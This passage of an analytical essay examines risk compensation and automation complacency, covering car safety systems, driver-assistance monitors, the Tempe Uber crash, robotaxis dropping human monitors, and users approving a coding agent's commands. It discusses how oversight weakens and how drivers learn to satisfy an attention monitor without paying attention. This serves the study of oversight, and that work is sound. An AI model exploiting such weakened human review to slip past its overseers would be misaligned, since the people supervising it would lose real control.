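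In Webb's figures, stability control roughly halved the odds of such a rollover, and each extra mile per hour raised them by 4.7 percent, so drivers would need to travel about 14 miles per hour faster to cancel the benefit. This calculation is rough, because it uses police estimates of speed for vehicles that had already crashed, and higher speed also causes crashes of other kinds. Still, it seems very unlikely that drivers would cancel the whole benefit through speed alone. By comparison, cars with antilock brakes in Ohio were driven less than half a mile per hour faster than cars without them.

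### What drivers say they would do

The most direct evidence that drivers compensate for stability control comes from a Swedish questionnaire. In *Car drivers’ perceptions of electronic stability control (ESC) systems* (Forward, Vadeby and Wiklund, 2011), people reported driving more carelessly when they believed they had the system.

*Car drivers perceptions of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) and Anti-lock Braking Systems* (Vadeby, 2009) reports a survey sent in autumn 2008 to 1,000 drivers of cars with stability control and 1,000 drivers of cars without it, of whom 959 replied. One question described a badly rutted country road in pouring rain, with large puddles and a speed limit of 90 kilometres per hour. Drivers rated how likely they would be to drive at 90 in a car with stability control and in a car without it. They rated themselves more likely to do so with stability control.

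These answers are intentions. Vadeby notes that the researchers did not observe anyone's driving, and that the answers might partly reflect people's ideas of how the system should be used. The format may also have exaggerated the difference, because people who answer the same question twice, with only the equipment changed, can guess that the equipment is supposed to matter.

The survey also found that over 35 percent of drivers without stability control wrongly believed they had it. If belief alone makes people less careful, some drivers in the comparison group were compensating for protection they didn't have. Crash studies would then underestimate compensation, because it would raise crashes in both groups.

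Measured behaviour would be better evidence, but only from experiments in which drivers are free to change how they drive. *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* is about a related device, which helps the driver stay in lane by applying force to the steering wheel. Most earlier experiments on it kept the car's speed constant, so they could not have shown whether drivers sped up.

### Automatic emergency braking

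The largest study of automatic emergency braking is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, published in January 2025, from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). It combines carmakers' equipment records with police crash reports, and covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, according to MITRE (2025), which publishes the partnership's work. The reduction grew from 46 percent for 2015–2017 models to 52 percent for 2021–2023 models.

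In November 2025, PARTS's *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury* reported up to 60 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries. A larger effect on injuries makes sense, because automatic braking also lowers the speed of the collisions it doesn't prevent.

Crashes into the vehicle ahead should become more common if drivers follow too closely or look away because they expect the car to brake for them. Such habits clearly haven't cancelled the benefit of automatic braking, but they may have reduced it. The growing benefit in newer models doesn't show whether they have, since better sensors could easily outweigh the effect of drivers gradually becoming less careful.

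The result for people outside vehicles is much weaker. According to MITRE, systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 9 percent. These crashes are less useful for judging whether drivers rely on the system than they were for stability control, because this system is designed to prevent them. The 9 percent reduction might mean that the system often fails to stop in time, or that it prevents more crashes than that but drivers have become less watchful.

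#### A comparison within the same model

*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018. It examined driver-assistance packages, which could include automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings, blind-spot protection and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Carmakers often fitted these packages to expensive versions of a model first. The Acura MDX, for example, got one on its top version in 2015 and its middle version in 2018, while the basic version still had none. The researchers could therefore compare crashes of different versions of the same model before and after a package was added.

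Single-vehicle crashes fell by 14 percent and crashes with other vehicles by 11 percent. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by about a third. For fatal crashes with other vehicles, the estimate was a 1 percent reduction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 22 percent reduction to a 28 percent increase.

These smaller percentages don't contradict the PARTS result. If a car runs into another vehicle in a fifth of its multi-vehicle crashes, halving those crashes reduces the total by only 10 percent. The Texas study also counted every car for which the package was available, though some buyers may not have chosen it, which would make the benefit look smaller.

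Maheshri and Winston had helped write the 2006 study that concluded changes in driving cancelled out the benefit of antilock brakes. This time they found a clear net benefit. They did not try to separate out compensation, since the net figure already includes any change in driving. They note that the effect varied little with a vehicle's size or price, and see no sign in this that drivers' attitudes to risk had led them to change their behaviour systematically. This is weak evidence against compensation, because if drivers of every kind of vehicle became slightly less attentive, the benefit would be smaller for all of them but still similar across vehicles.

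In this study, the estimated distance driven rose by 4 percent, which could well be chance, so a fall in mileage doesn't explain the fall in crashes. Neither this study nor the PARTS summaries report how closely drivers followed the vehicle ahead or where they were looking.

### When do people compensate?

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes four conditions proposed by Hedlund in 2000. Compensation is unlikely unless all of them hold:

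- people notice the safety measure;
- it affects them, for example by making the task easier or making them feel safer;
- they have a motive to change their behaviour;
- they are free to change it.

Motive and freedom do little to explain the differences between the three car systems. A driver in a hurry gains the same time by speeding in any car, and the police rarely limit how closely people follow the car ahead. The first two conditions must therefore explain the differences.

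In the Swedish survey, 90 percent of drivers with stability control knew they had it, but Kahane writes that drivers are often unaware when it has acted. Automatic emergency braking rarely acts, but it is hard to miss when it does. Maheshri and colleagues raise the possibility that its warnings might teach people to keep a longer distance from the car ahead.

The second condition distinguishes between the systems better. Antilock brakes change how the car responds whenever the driver brakes hard on a slippery road, so drivers can learn how much closer they can follow. Stability control doesn't change how the car takes an ordinary bend, and automatic emergency braking doesn't affect how it follows another car until a collision is close. Drivers may feel safer with these two systems, but they get little practice in using the protection.

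A policy can adapt to its shield without detecting it, because training favours whatever earns more reward. How often the shield acts may still matter. In the spacecraft docking experiments, training with the shield raised the share of steps with an intervention by more under projection than under backup switching, which acts only at the last moment.

#### Preventing crashes or reducing injuries

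Many researchers expect people to compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that reduce injuries. Vrolix traces the idea to Lund and O'Neill, who argued in 1986 that better brakes give drivers immediate feedback while protection against injury usually gives none. Harless and Hoffer later found stronger signs of compensation for studded snow tyres than for devices that reduce injuries. The Oslo taxi study is also consistent with this expectation.

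Evidence on whether drivers compensate for seat belts, which reduce injuries, is mixed. Harvey and Durbin found that after Britain's seat-belt law, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, but deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists. They left open whether compensation had caused the increases. In the United States, Evans and Graham found that belt laws reduced deaths in cars by about 8 percent. They also found 8.7 percent more pedestrian deaths in states where the police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for another offence. This weaker enforcement probably persuaded fewer people to start wearing belts, so compensation does not obviously explain that increase.

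Stability control and automatic emergency braking both prevent crashes, so the hypothesis predicts that drivers will compensate for them more than for seat belts. The large net benefits don't refute this, because we don't know how much of the benefit drivers gave up by compensating. They do show that a device can prevent crashes without losing most of its value. Lund and O'Neill's reason for the hypothesis seems more useful than the hypothesis itself. They argued that compensation depends on whether drivers get feedback they can act on, and these two systems provide little of it in ordinary driving.

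That explanation was made to fit the results for three devices after they were known, and the devices differ in other ways too. For instance, stability control works whatever the driver does with the brake pedal, while antilock brakes need firm, steady pressure. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn recommend assigning new systems to drivers at random and recording the drivers' behaviour and crashes for several years. The Munich taxi experiment came close to this in the 1980s.

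## Do people who supervise automation become less careful?

Antilock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking leave the driving to a person and step in when something goes wrong. Newer driver assistance reverses these roles, so the machine steers and controls the speed while the person watches the road and takes over if the machine makes a mistake. Because the person now acts as the shield, the worry is that the shield itself gets weaker. With the older systems, the worry was that protection would make the driver reckless.

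As with any flawed shield, the number of accidents depends on how many dangerous errors there are and what share of them get through. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors in 100,000 miles and an attentive supervisor misses 1 percent of them, which gives one accident. An improved version makes only 10. If the supervisor starts to look away because errors are so rare, and misses 10 percent, there is still one accident. If they miss 5 percent, the improvement halves the accidents instead of cutting them by nine-tenths, as it would have if they had stayed attentive.

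### Speed under adaptive cruise control

With adaptive cruise control, the driver still chooses the top speed. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Engineers call the combination partial automation, and the driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time.

Monfort, Reagan and colleagues lent 40 Boston-area drivers a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks (*Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, 2022). In free-flowing traffic, the probability of speeding was 77 percent when drivers controlled the car themselves, 95 percent when they used adaptive cruise control and 96 percent when they also used lane centring. The differences were largest on motorway-type roads with a 55 mph limit.

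The extra speed was small. Drivers who were speeding went 6.1 miles per hour over the limit without either system and about 7 over with either one, according to the summary of *Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering*. Where the limit is 55 miles per hour, the difference adds about 3 percent to the energy of a crash.

Speeding with adaptive cruise control looks like risk compensation, but convenience may also explain it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021) describes drivers who "set and forget" a speed above the limit. A driver using the pedal drifts above and below the limit, while one who sets the system 5 miles per hour over it speeds the whole time. The drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so on stretches where they would have driven fast anyway.

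CleanTechnica (2024) also links adaptive cruise control to safer habits such as longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes. Oslo's taxi drivers followed more closely when they had antilock brakes, but adaptive cruise control keeps the distance itself, so the driver has less chance to cancel that part of the benefit by driving closer.

### Attention over weeks of use

Paying attention is closer to a supervisor's job than choosing a speed, which the driver still does. IIHS and MIT's AgeLab have measured drivers' attention in several month-long trials.

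After a month of using Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, drivers in one early trial were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Adaptive cruise control alone had a weaker effect.

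IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two later trials. In the first, 29 volunteers each had a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group didn't change, but its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start.

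The comparison between driving with and without the system has the same weakness as the speeding study. Someone may switch on Pilot Assist because they already want to answer a message. The change over the month is better evidence because it was measured in the same people using the same system. The third group can't show whether the software updates helped, since the researchers were by then recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways.

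#### Learning to satisfy the monitor

In the second trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3. Tesla's system, Autopilot, measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it showed a reminder, then sounded increasingly urgent alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

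Over 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Roughly half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so an alert is a poor measure of inattention. Only 72 alerts escalated. Of those, 16 ended in a lockout, and a single driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts.

From the first week of the month to the fourth, reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent while escalations fell by 64 percent. The drivers had learned how long they could wait and how little they had to do. They also looked away, took both hands off the wheel and did other things around the alerts more often than before.

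Autopilot's reminders were meant to keep drivers attentive in their role as the safety shield, but they rewarded nudging the wheel, so drivers learned to do that. A policy trained with an intervention penalty has a similar incentive to avoid whatever triggers the penalty, which may not be the danger. IIHS concludes that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour, but that better safeguards are needed for the change to make drivers more attentive. The trial had 14 drivers and didn't count crashes, so it can't show how much danger the new habits added.

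A different remedy is to leave the driver something to do. Some systems let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. Owners of such systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The figures come from a questionnaire, and more cautious people may have bought those cars.

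### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The insurance evidence gives little sign that lane centring prevents many crashes, a benefit that might have justified some inattention. CleanTechnica reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, did not reduce these claims further.

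eDriving reports that, among BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, such claims were 13 percent lower for cars with warning and emergency braking, and 25 percent lower for cars that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction. The benefit may therefore come from automatic control of following distance, with lane centring contributing little.

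Nissan's system may not be the reason that cars equipped with it have fewer rear-end crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* reports that Rogues with ProPILOT had 26 percent fewer of these crashes on motorway-type roads than Rogues with emergency braking alone, and 43 percent fewer on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on. Much of the difference on the slower roads must come from something else about the cars or their owners. For example, the cars with ProPILOT generally had better headlights.

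In an earlier bulletin, HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation for insurance data, took the first Nissan figures as evidence that ProPILOT was preventing crashes. By 2024 the two organisations had changed their minds, and IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS, 2024).

But these results don't show that the system is harmless, or that inattention cancelled a benefit. Suppose a tenth of a car's crashes would happen on trips where the driver uses partial automation. Total crashes would change by only 3 percent if the system prevented 30 percent of those crashes, or if inattention caused 30 percent more of them. Either change would be hard to detect by comparing total crashes for cars with and without the system, so researchers need to know whether the system was on at the time of each crash.

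Police reports can't fill the gap, because they rarely record inattention. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared the reports with data from safe-driving apps. The apps showed that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes, but the police noted phone use in less than 1 percent. Drivers who volunteer for such apps may use their phones less than most, so the true shares could be higher.

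Concern about supervision has still grown. In June 2026, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reported the institute's view that some driver-assistance systems may increase distraction. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) described a survey whose respondents ranked misuse of these systems and distraction by in-car features above mechanical problems as risks to road safety. But an opinion survey doesn't add to the measurements, and the best of those still come from a few dozen drivers in cars that are now six to ten years old.

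### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

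| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian but never classifies her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and an attentive driver could now see her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| 1.4 | Volvo's own emergency braking would have started, in a simulation |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the operator |
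| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit the pedestrian. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. Video from inside the car showed that she had looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road.

Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was set to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. In 17 of them, its emergency braking avoided her because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. The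 simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test the same model of car also either avoided a collision or had a much slower one.

Uber's own software braked in an emergency only if it could prevent the crash altogether, and otherwise relied on the operator. About five months earlier, Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The system's engineers were therefore relying on the operator as a safety shield while the operator was relying on the system.

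#### Was it complacency?

The NTSB describes automation complacency as a drop in performance caused by inadequate monitoring of an automated system. It cites studies of simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aviation crashes, as well as the grounding of a passenger ship. People detect failures less well when failures are rare, so they may supervise a more reliable system less well. The operator had supervised this route 73 times since her training.

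The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Cameras in the cars faced the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts an operator who looks away for several seconds.

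In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects to the verdict. He agrees that repeating the same uneventful route inevitably wears down a driver's vigilance, but argues that calling this "complacency" blames the operator's state of mind. If any operator would have stopped watching, the fault lies with a plan that needed someone to watch. The objection is stronger for the gradual loss of attention than for the television show, which the operator chose to play. But a company that knows some operators will play shows can check its recordings.

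The crash doesn't prove that supervising made this operator less careful. The board published an analysis of her gaze for the last trip only, so nobody can tell whether she watched more closely on her first. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was switching off, and she took control within three seconds, which suggests that she had come to rely on its warnings. Tesla's drivers also responded to their reminders in about three seconds. A person who responds quickly to alerts can still be a poor shield, because the most dangerous errors are often those the system doesn't detect and so gives no warning of.

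### Removing the monitors from robotaxis

When a robotaxi company removes the human monitor from its cars, it is testing on public roads without a shield that the software had throughout its development. If the company treated every takeover by a monitor as an error to fix, the takeovers worked like an intervention penalty, and the software may need the monitor very little. But if monitors corrected a weakness that the engineers never heard about, that weakness will appear once the monitors are gone.

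Waymo has by far the best published record. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million miles that its cars drove between 2021 and 2024 without a human driver on board. They read the description of each crash and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars also ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often.

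This is good evidence that a driving system can lose its monitor and still crash less than people do, but it doesn't show that losing the monitor made no difference. Of Waymo's 89 crashes of this kind, 64 happened without a driver in the car and 25 with one. Waymo publishes its mileage only for driverless operation, so we can't compare the two rates. The supervised rate would be about the same as the driverless rate if the 25 crashes happened over 20 million miles, and four times as high if they happened over 5 million.

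Even the missing mileage wouldn't settle the question, because companies presumably keep monitors where the software or the city is new, so supervised miles may be harder. Crash records also leave out the crashes that monitors prevent by braking in time. To answer the question, we would need to make the same comparison as the shield experiments, running the same software on the same streets with and without a monitor. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require mileage reports by month, place and type of operation, which would be a start.

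#### Tesla in 2025 and 2026

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. The US road safety agency soon asked about apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

It is hard to say when the observers left. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs, based on data from a website that tracks the cars, that the whole Austin fleet was running without them. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had announced their removal seven months earlier, according to the Chinese news report *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026). So for much of 2026, an outsider who heard of a crash in Austin could not assume that the car had no observer.

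*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports Tesla's claim in July 2026 that its unsupervised cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". If "notable" means serious enough to report to the police, a fleet crashing at the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance, and would have none about one time in five. Given this record, the cars could be much safer than human drivers or no safer.

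On 3 September, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The road safety agency said the next day that it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). By 19 November the cars had been in eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). We can't judge whether that is a good record without knowing how many miles the cars drove, how severe the crashes were and who caused them. Waymo's driverless cars were the striking vehicle in only 11 of their 64 crashes.

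People can still be involved when there is no monitor in the car. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help. According to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, one of four crash reports that Tesla filed with the agency by July 2026 is classed as a remote-operator collision. So the crash figures for "driverless" cars still reflect some human involvement, though less than with a monitor in the car, and remote staff can apparently cause crashes as well as prevent them.

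### Approving the commands of a coding agent

Supervision is sometimes easier to measure outside driving, because software records every decision. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. For a long time, it asked the user by default to approve each action, so the user's role was almost the same as a safety shield's.

Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in a study published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 percent (summarised in *measuring agent autonomy*). Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The researchers caution that some of the increase in sessions without approvals may come from users who always wanted to give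 the agent more independence but took a while to change the settings (reprinted in The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

Users who keep approval prompts on may not read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests to run a command. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent were safe.

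Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research firm. During each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent refused when it came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose.

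An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 it let through. If they had noticed danger independently of the software, we would expect them to catch about 16. Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most individual users and published these results to justify that decision, so an independent test would be useful. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

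### When is it reasonable to check less?

Watching less isn't always a mistake. Suppose a command has a probability p of being harmful, the harm costs L, and a reviewer would notice it with probability d. Checking is worth its cost c only if

p × d × L > c

If checking a command takes 10 seconds, repairing the damage from a harmful one takes 10 hours, and the reviewer notices half of all harmful commands, checking saves time on average as long as more than one command in 1,800 is harmful. The user should therefore check an agent that errs once in 500 commands, but can reasonably stop checking one that errs once in 10,000. For a tired reviewer who notices only 5 percent of harmful commands, checking saves time only if more than one command in 180 is harmful.

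The NTSB quotes a NASA definition of complacency that requires an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". By that definition, a fall in monitoring is complacency only if the system's reliability doesn't justify it. Claude Code's experienced users may have moved their attention to where it is more useful, as their more frequent interruptions suggest. Users also rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, but only 3 percent of its individual commands. Neither pattern is conclusive, because people reject plans for being unhelpful as well as dangerous, and users who have switched off approvals can object only by interrupting. The testers who approved a clearly dangerous command are a clearer case of complacency.

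For drivers, a crash is so harmful that looking away is rarely worth the risk. IIHS reports that looking away from the road for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash, and partial automation still has trouble with many common road features. Drivers can hardly judge its reliability from their own experience either. The operator in Tempe had completed 73 loops of 11.2 miles, or about 820 miles. Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied had one police-reported crash in about 250,000 miles, so a system could be many times worse than a human driver and still complete 820 miles without a crash. A passenger in a driverless Waymo, by contrast, has 50 million miles of records to justify reading a book.

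## What happens when people lose protection they are used to?

Suppose someone who has driven with antilock brakes for ten years borrows an old car without them, and the car in front stops suddenly on a wet road. The driver may be following too closely, out of a habit that suited the better brakes. Or the driver may have forgotten how to pump the pedal to keep the wheels from locking, or may never have known, having learned to drive with antilock brakes. A warning might be enough to change the habit, but the driver would need practice to regain a forgotten skill, or teaching if they never had it.

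The human counterpart of the unshielded test would be to move drivers from cars with antilock brakes or driver assistance into cars without them and record how they drive. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest substitutes are studies of people who drive manually a few minutes after automated driving, laboratory tasks in which the experimenter helps a learner and then stops, and one study of doctors.

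### Following distance after automated driving

In an experiment published in 2014, researchers in Germany studied drivers who had just left an automated convoy. Nineteen people first drove a simulator manually for 12 kilometres behind another car, choosing their own distance. The simulator then took over for 33 kilometres and kept them 0.3 seconds behind the car ahead, which is about 8 metres at 100 kilometres per hour. They then drove manually for another 12 kilometres.

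Their average gap was 2.7 seconds (about 75 metres) before the convoy and 2.1 seconds (about 58 metres) after it. Each driver's shortest gap fell from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds on average, and a few drivers went as low as 0.5. If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the rear car avoids a collision only if its driver reacts within the gap. A driver who needs 1.3 seconds to react would be safe at 1.5 seconds but not at 1.1.

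The effect faded within about 10 kilometres of leaving the convoy, or six minutes at that speed, as the drivers gradually dropped back to roughly the distance they had kept just before it. A control group of 22 people drove the whole route manually and did not move closer, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the closer following. But the researchers added this group later, at a different university, so people were not randomly assigned to the convoy. Both groups also weaved more within their lane towards the end, so that was probably an effect of time at the wheel.

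Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested whether the gap kept by the automation affects how drivers follow a car manually afterwards. They analysed data from 28 drivers in a University of Leeds simulator, on an urban road with a 40 mph limit. Each driver followed a car manually for about five minutes, then had four automated stretches of about the same length, each followed by more manual driving. The automation kept a gap of 0.5 seconds in two of the stretches and 1.5 seconds in the other two.

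The drivers' own average gap fell from 3.78 seconds at the start to 2.7 after automation. Much of that fall may be unrelated to automation. Louw and colleagues had no comparison group that drove manually throughout, and the starting gap was unusually long, since drivers on real roads typically leave between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds. They acknowledge that people may have left longer gaps at first because the simulator was unfamiliar.

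The comparison between the two automated gaps is better evidence, because half the drivers had the short gap first and half had the long one first. The drivers' own gap shrank by 1.25 seconds after the short automated gap and by 0.9 seconds after the long one, a difference of about 6 metres at 40 miles per hour. Even after the short automated gap, the drivers left about 2.5 seconds, which is at the cautious end of what people do on real roads.

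#### Did the drivers choose to take more risk?

Most of the Leeds drivers disliked the short gap, and 84 percent said the system had not kept a safe distance. They also seem not to have noticed that they were following more closely themselves. Their answers about whether automation had changed their driving did not match the measurements, and after the longer gap their answers tended to be the opposite of what was measured. Half of the drivers played a game on a touch screen during the automated stretches, and they moved closer by as much as those who were free to watch the road.

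Louw and colleagues suggest that drivers get used to short distances at which nothing bad happens, and then accept more risk when they take back control. This would be risk compensation that outlasts the protection. But the drivers' perception may have changed instead, since a gap of 50 metres may look long after twenty minutes at 8 metres. The quick recovery in the convoy experiment fits this explanation better. Nothing frightening happened to those drivers after they left the convoy, so if they had concluded that short gaps were safe, they had no obvious reason to change their minds within six minutes.

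The effect also appears outside simulators. Louw and colleagues cite a 2020 on-road study by Varotto and colleagues that found the same pattern after drivers had used adaptive cruise control. It remains unclear what happens after months of switching the automation on and off every day. Drivers may learn to correct for the effect, or they may permanently settle into a shorter gap.

### Steering after automated driving

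Drivers may also handle the car less well just after they take back control from automation. In simulators, these drivers steered around obstacles later and more sharply than people who had been driving all along. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem in a real car on a test track near Gothenburg.

Their 17 participants, all employees of Volvo Cars, followed another car around the track. During the automated stretches, which lasted either 4.5 or 14 minutes, they played a game on a tablet while a second driver in the back seat secretly drove the car. Their car then signaled them to take over. Five to seven seconds later, the car in front moved aside to reveal traffic cones that they had to steer between.

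Nobody crashed. After the short automated stretch, the drivers began to steer an average of 3.4 seconds before reaching the cones. After the long stretch the average was 3.2 seconds, and after manual driving it was 3.0. Their top speed near the cones was about 3 kilometres per hour higher after automation, and they cornered slightly harder. Pipkorn and colleagues think the drivers may have slowed down while finding the accelerator and then hurried to catch up.

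Timing probably explains much of the contrast with the simulator results. In the earlier experiments, the request to take over came as the obstacle appeared, so the delay in steering included the time spent putting down a game and grasping the wheel. On the track, most drivers had their hands on the wheel before they could see the cones. The manual test also always came before the automated ones, so drivers had more practice by the time they did the automated tests, which could have hidden a small loss of control.

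The clearest failure was in switching off the automation, which required drivers to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds. Four of the 17 drivers let go too soon and had to try again after the long stretch, but none did after the short one. People who rarely take back control may be more likely to forget how to do it than how to drive.

### Learning with constant help

Few experienced drivers would lose much skill in a quarter of an hour, but constant help may keep learners from acquiring the skill at all. Researchers who study movement check for this with a *retention test*, in which people practise with help and then perform without it, often a day or more later. This closely resembles testing a policy without its shield after training.

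In 1984 Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed the *guidance hypothesis*, which is that frequent help improves performance during practice, but learners come to rely on it and, once it stops, do worse than people who had less. The help may be physical, such as a device that steers the learner's hand to a target. More often, the experimenter tells the learner the result of each attempt, for example "40 milliseconds too slow".

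Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, explain why this might happen. A learner who is told the result of every attempt doesn't need to judge it, so may never learn to detect errors by feel. This makes no difference during practice but matters a great deal once the feedback stops. In their example, from research for the US Army, a soldier learns to shoot with excellent feedback and then has to fire through smoke or dust, unable to see whether the shots hit.

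People can use feedback about their errors to guide their next attempt. Someone who was 40 milliseconds too slow, for example, can move a little faster. When the experimenter stops giving results, the learner loses information that had guided every attempt. In this respect, the feedback is more like a shield than an intervention penalty, which reduced dependence in several experiments with policies. A finished policy doesn't receive its training penalties as an input, so removing them after training doesn't affect it.

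#### The retention tests

In two experiments, from 1978 and 1981, people practised moving a lever or slide to a set position. Some heard the result of every attempt, while others heard the result of only one in ten. The people who got constant feedback were more accurate during practice but made the most errors on a later day, without any feedback.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the people who heard one result in ten may have done better just from practising more. The experimenters gave everyone feedback ten times, so these people practised 100 times, while those who heard every result practised only 10 times.

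Schmidt and Shapiro therefore kept the amount of practice equal. Their 48 students had to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts and heard the result of each. A second group made 102 attempts but heard only every third result. A third group made 34 attempts and heard the result of each.

During practice, the group with less feedback made larger errors than the group with constant feedback, which had the same number of attempts. In a test without feedback two days later, the group that had practiced with less feedback made slightly smaller errors on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Schmidt and Shapiro nevertheless concluded that their six experiments as a whole supported the hypothesis. In some of the other experiments, learners heard their results only after a whole set of attempts. They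 did worse during practice but better on the retention test.

Physical guidance resembles a projection shield more closely, because the learner's hand reaches the target whatever the learner tries to do. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994) compared it with telling or showing learners their results. Some learners got frequent help throughout practice, while others got gradually less. Those who had frequent physical guidance did worst on the retention test. On another test, under changed conditions, the two groups that had frequent help of either kind were the least accurate.

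Fading resembles gradually removing a shield during training. It also reduces the total amount of help, so the experiment can't show whether the gradual change matters or only the reduction in help.

#### How strong is the effect?

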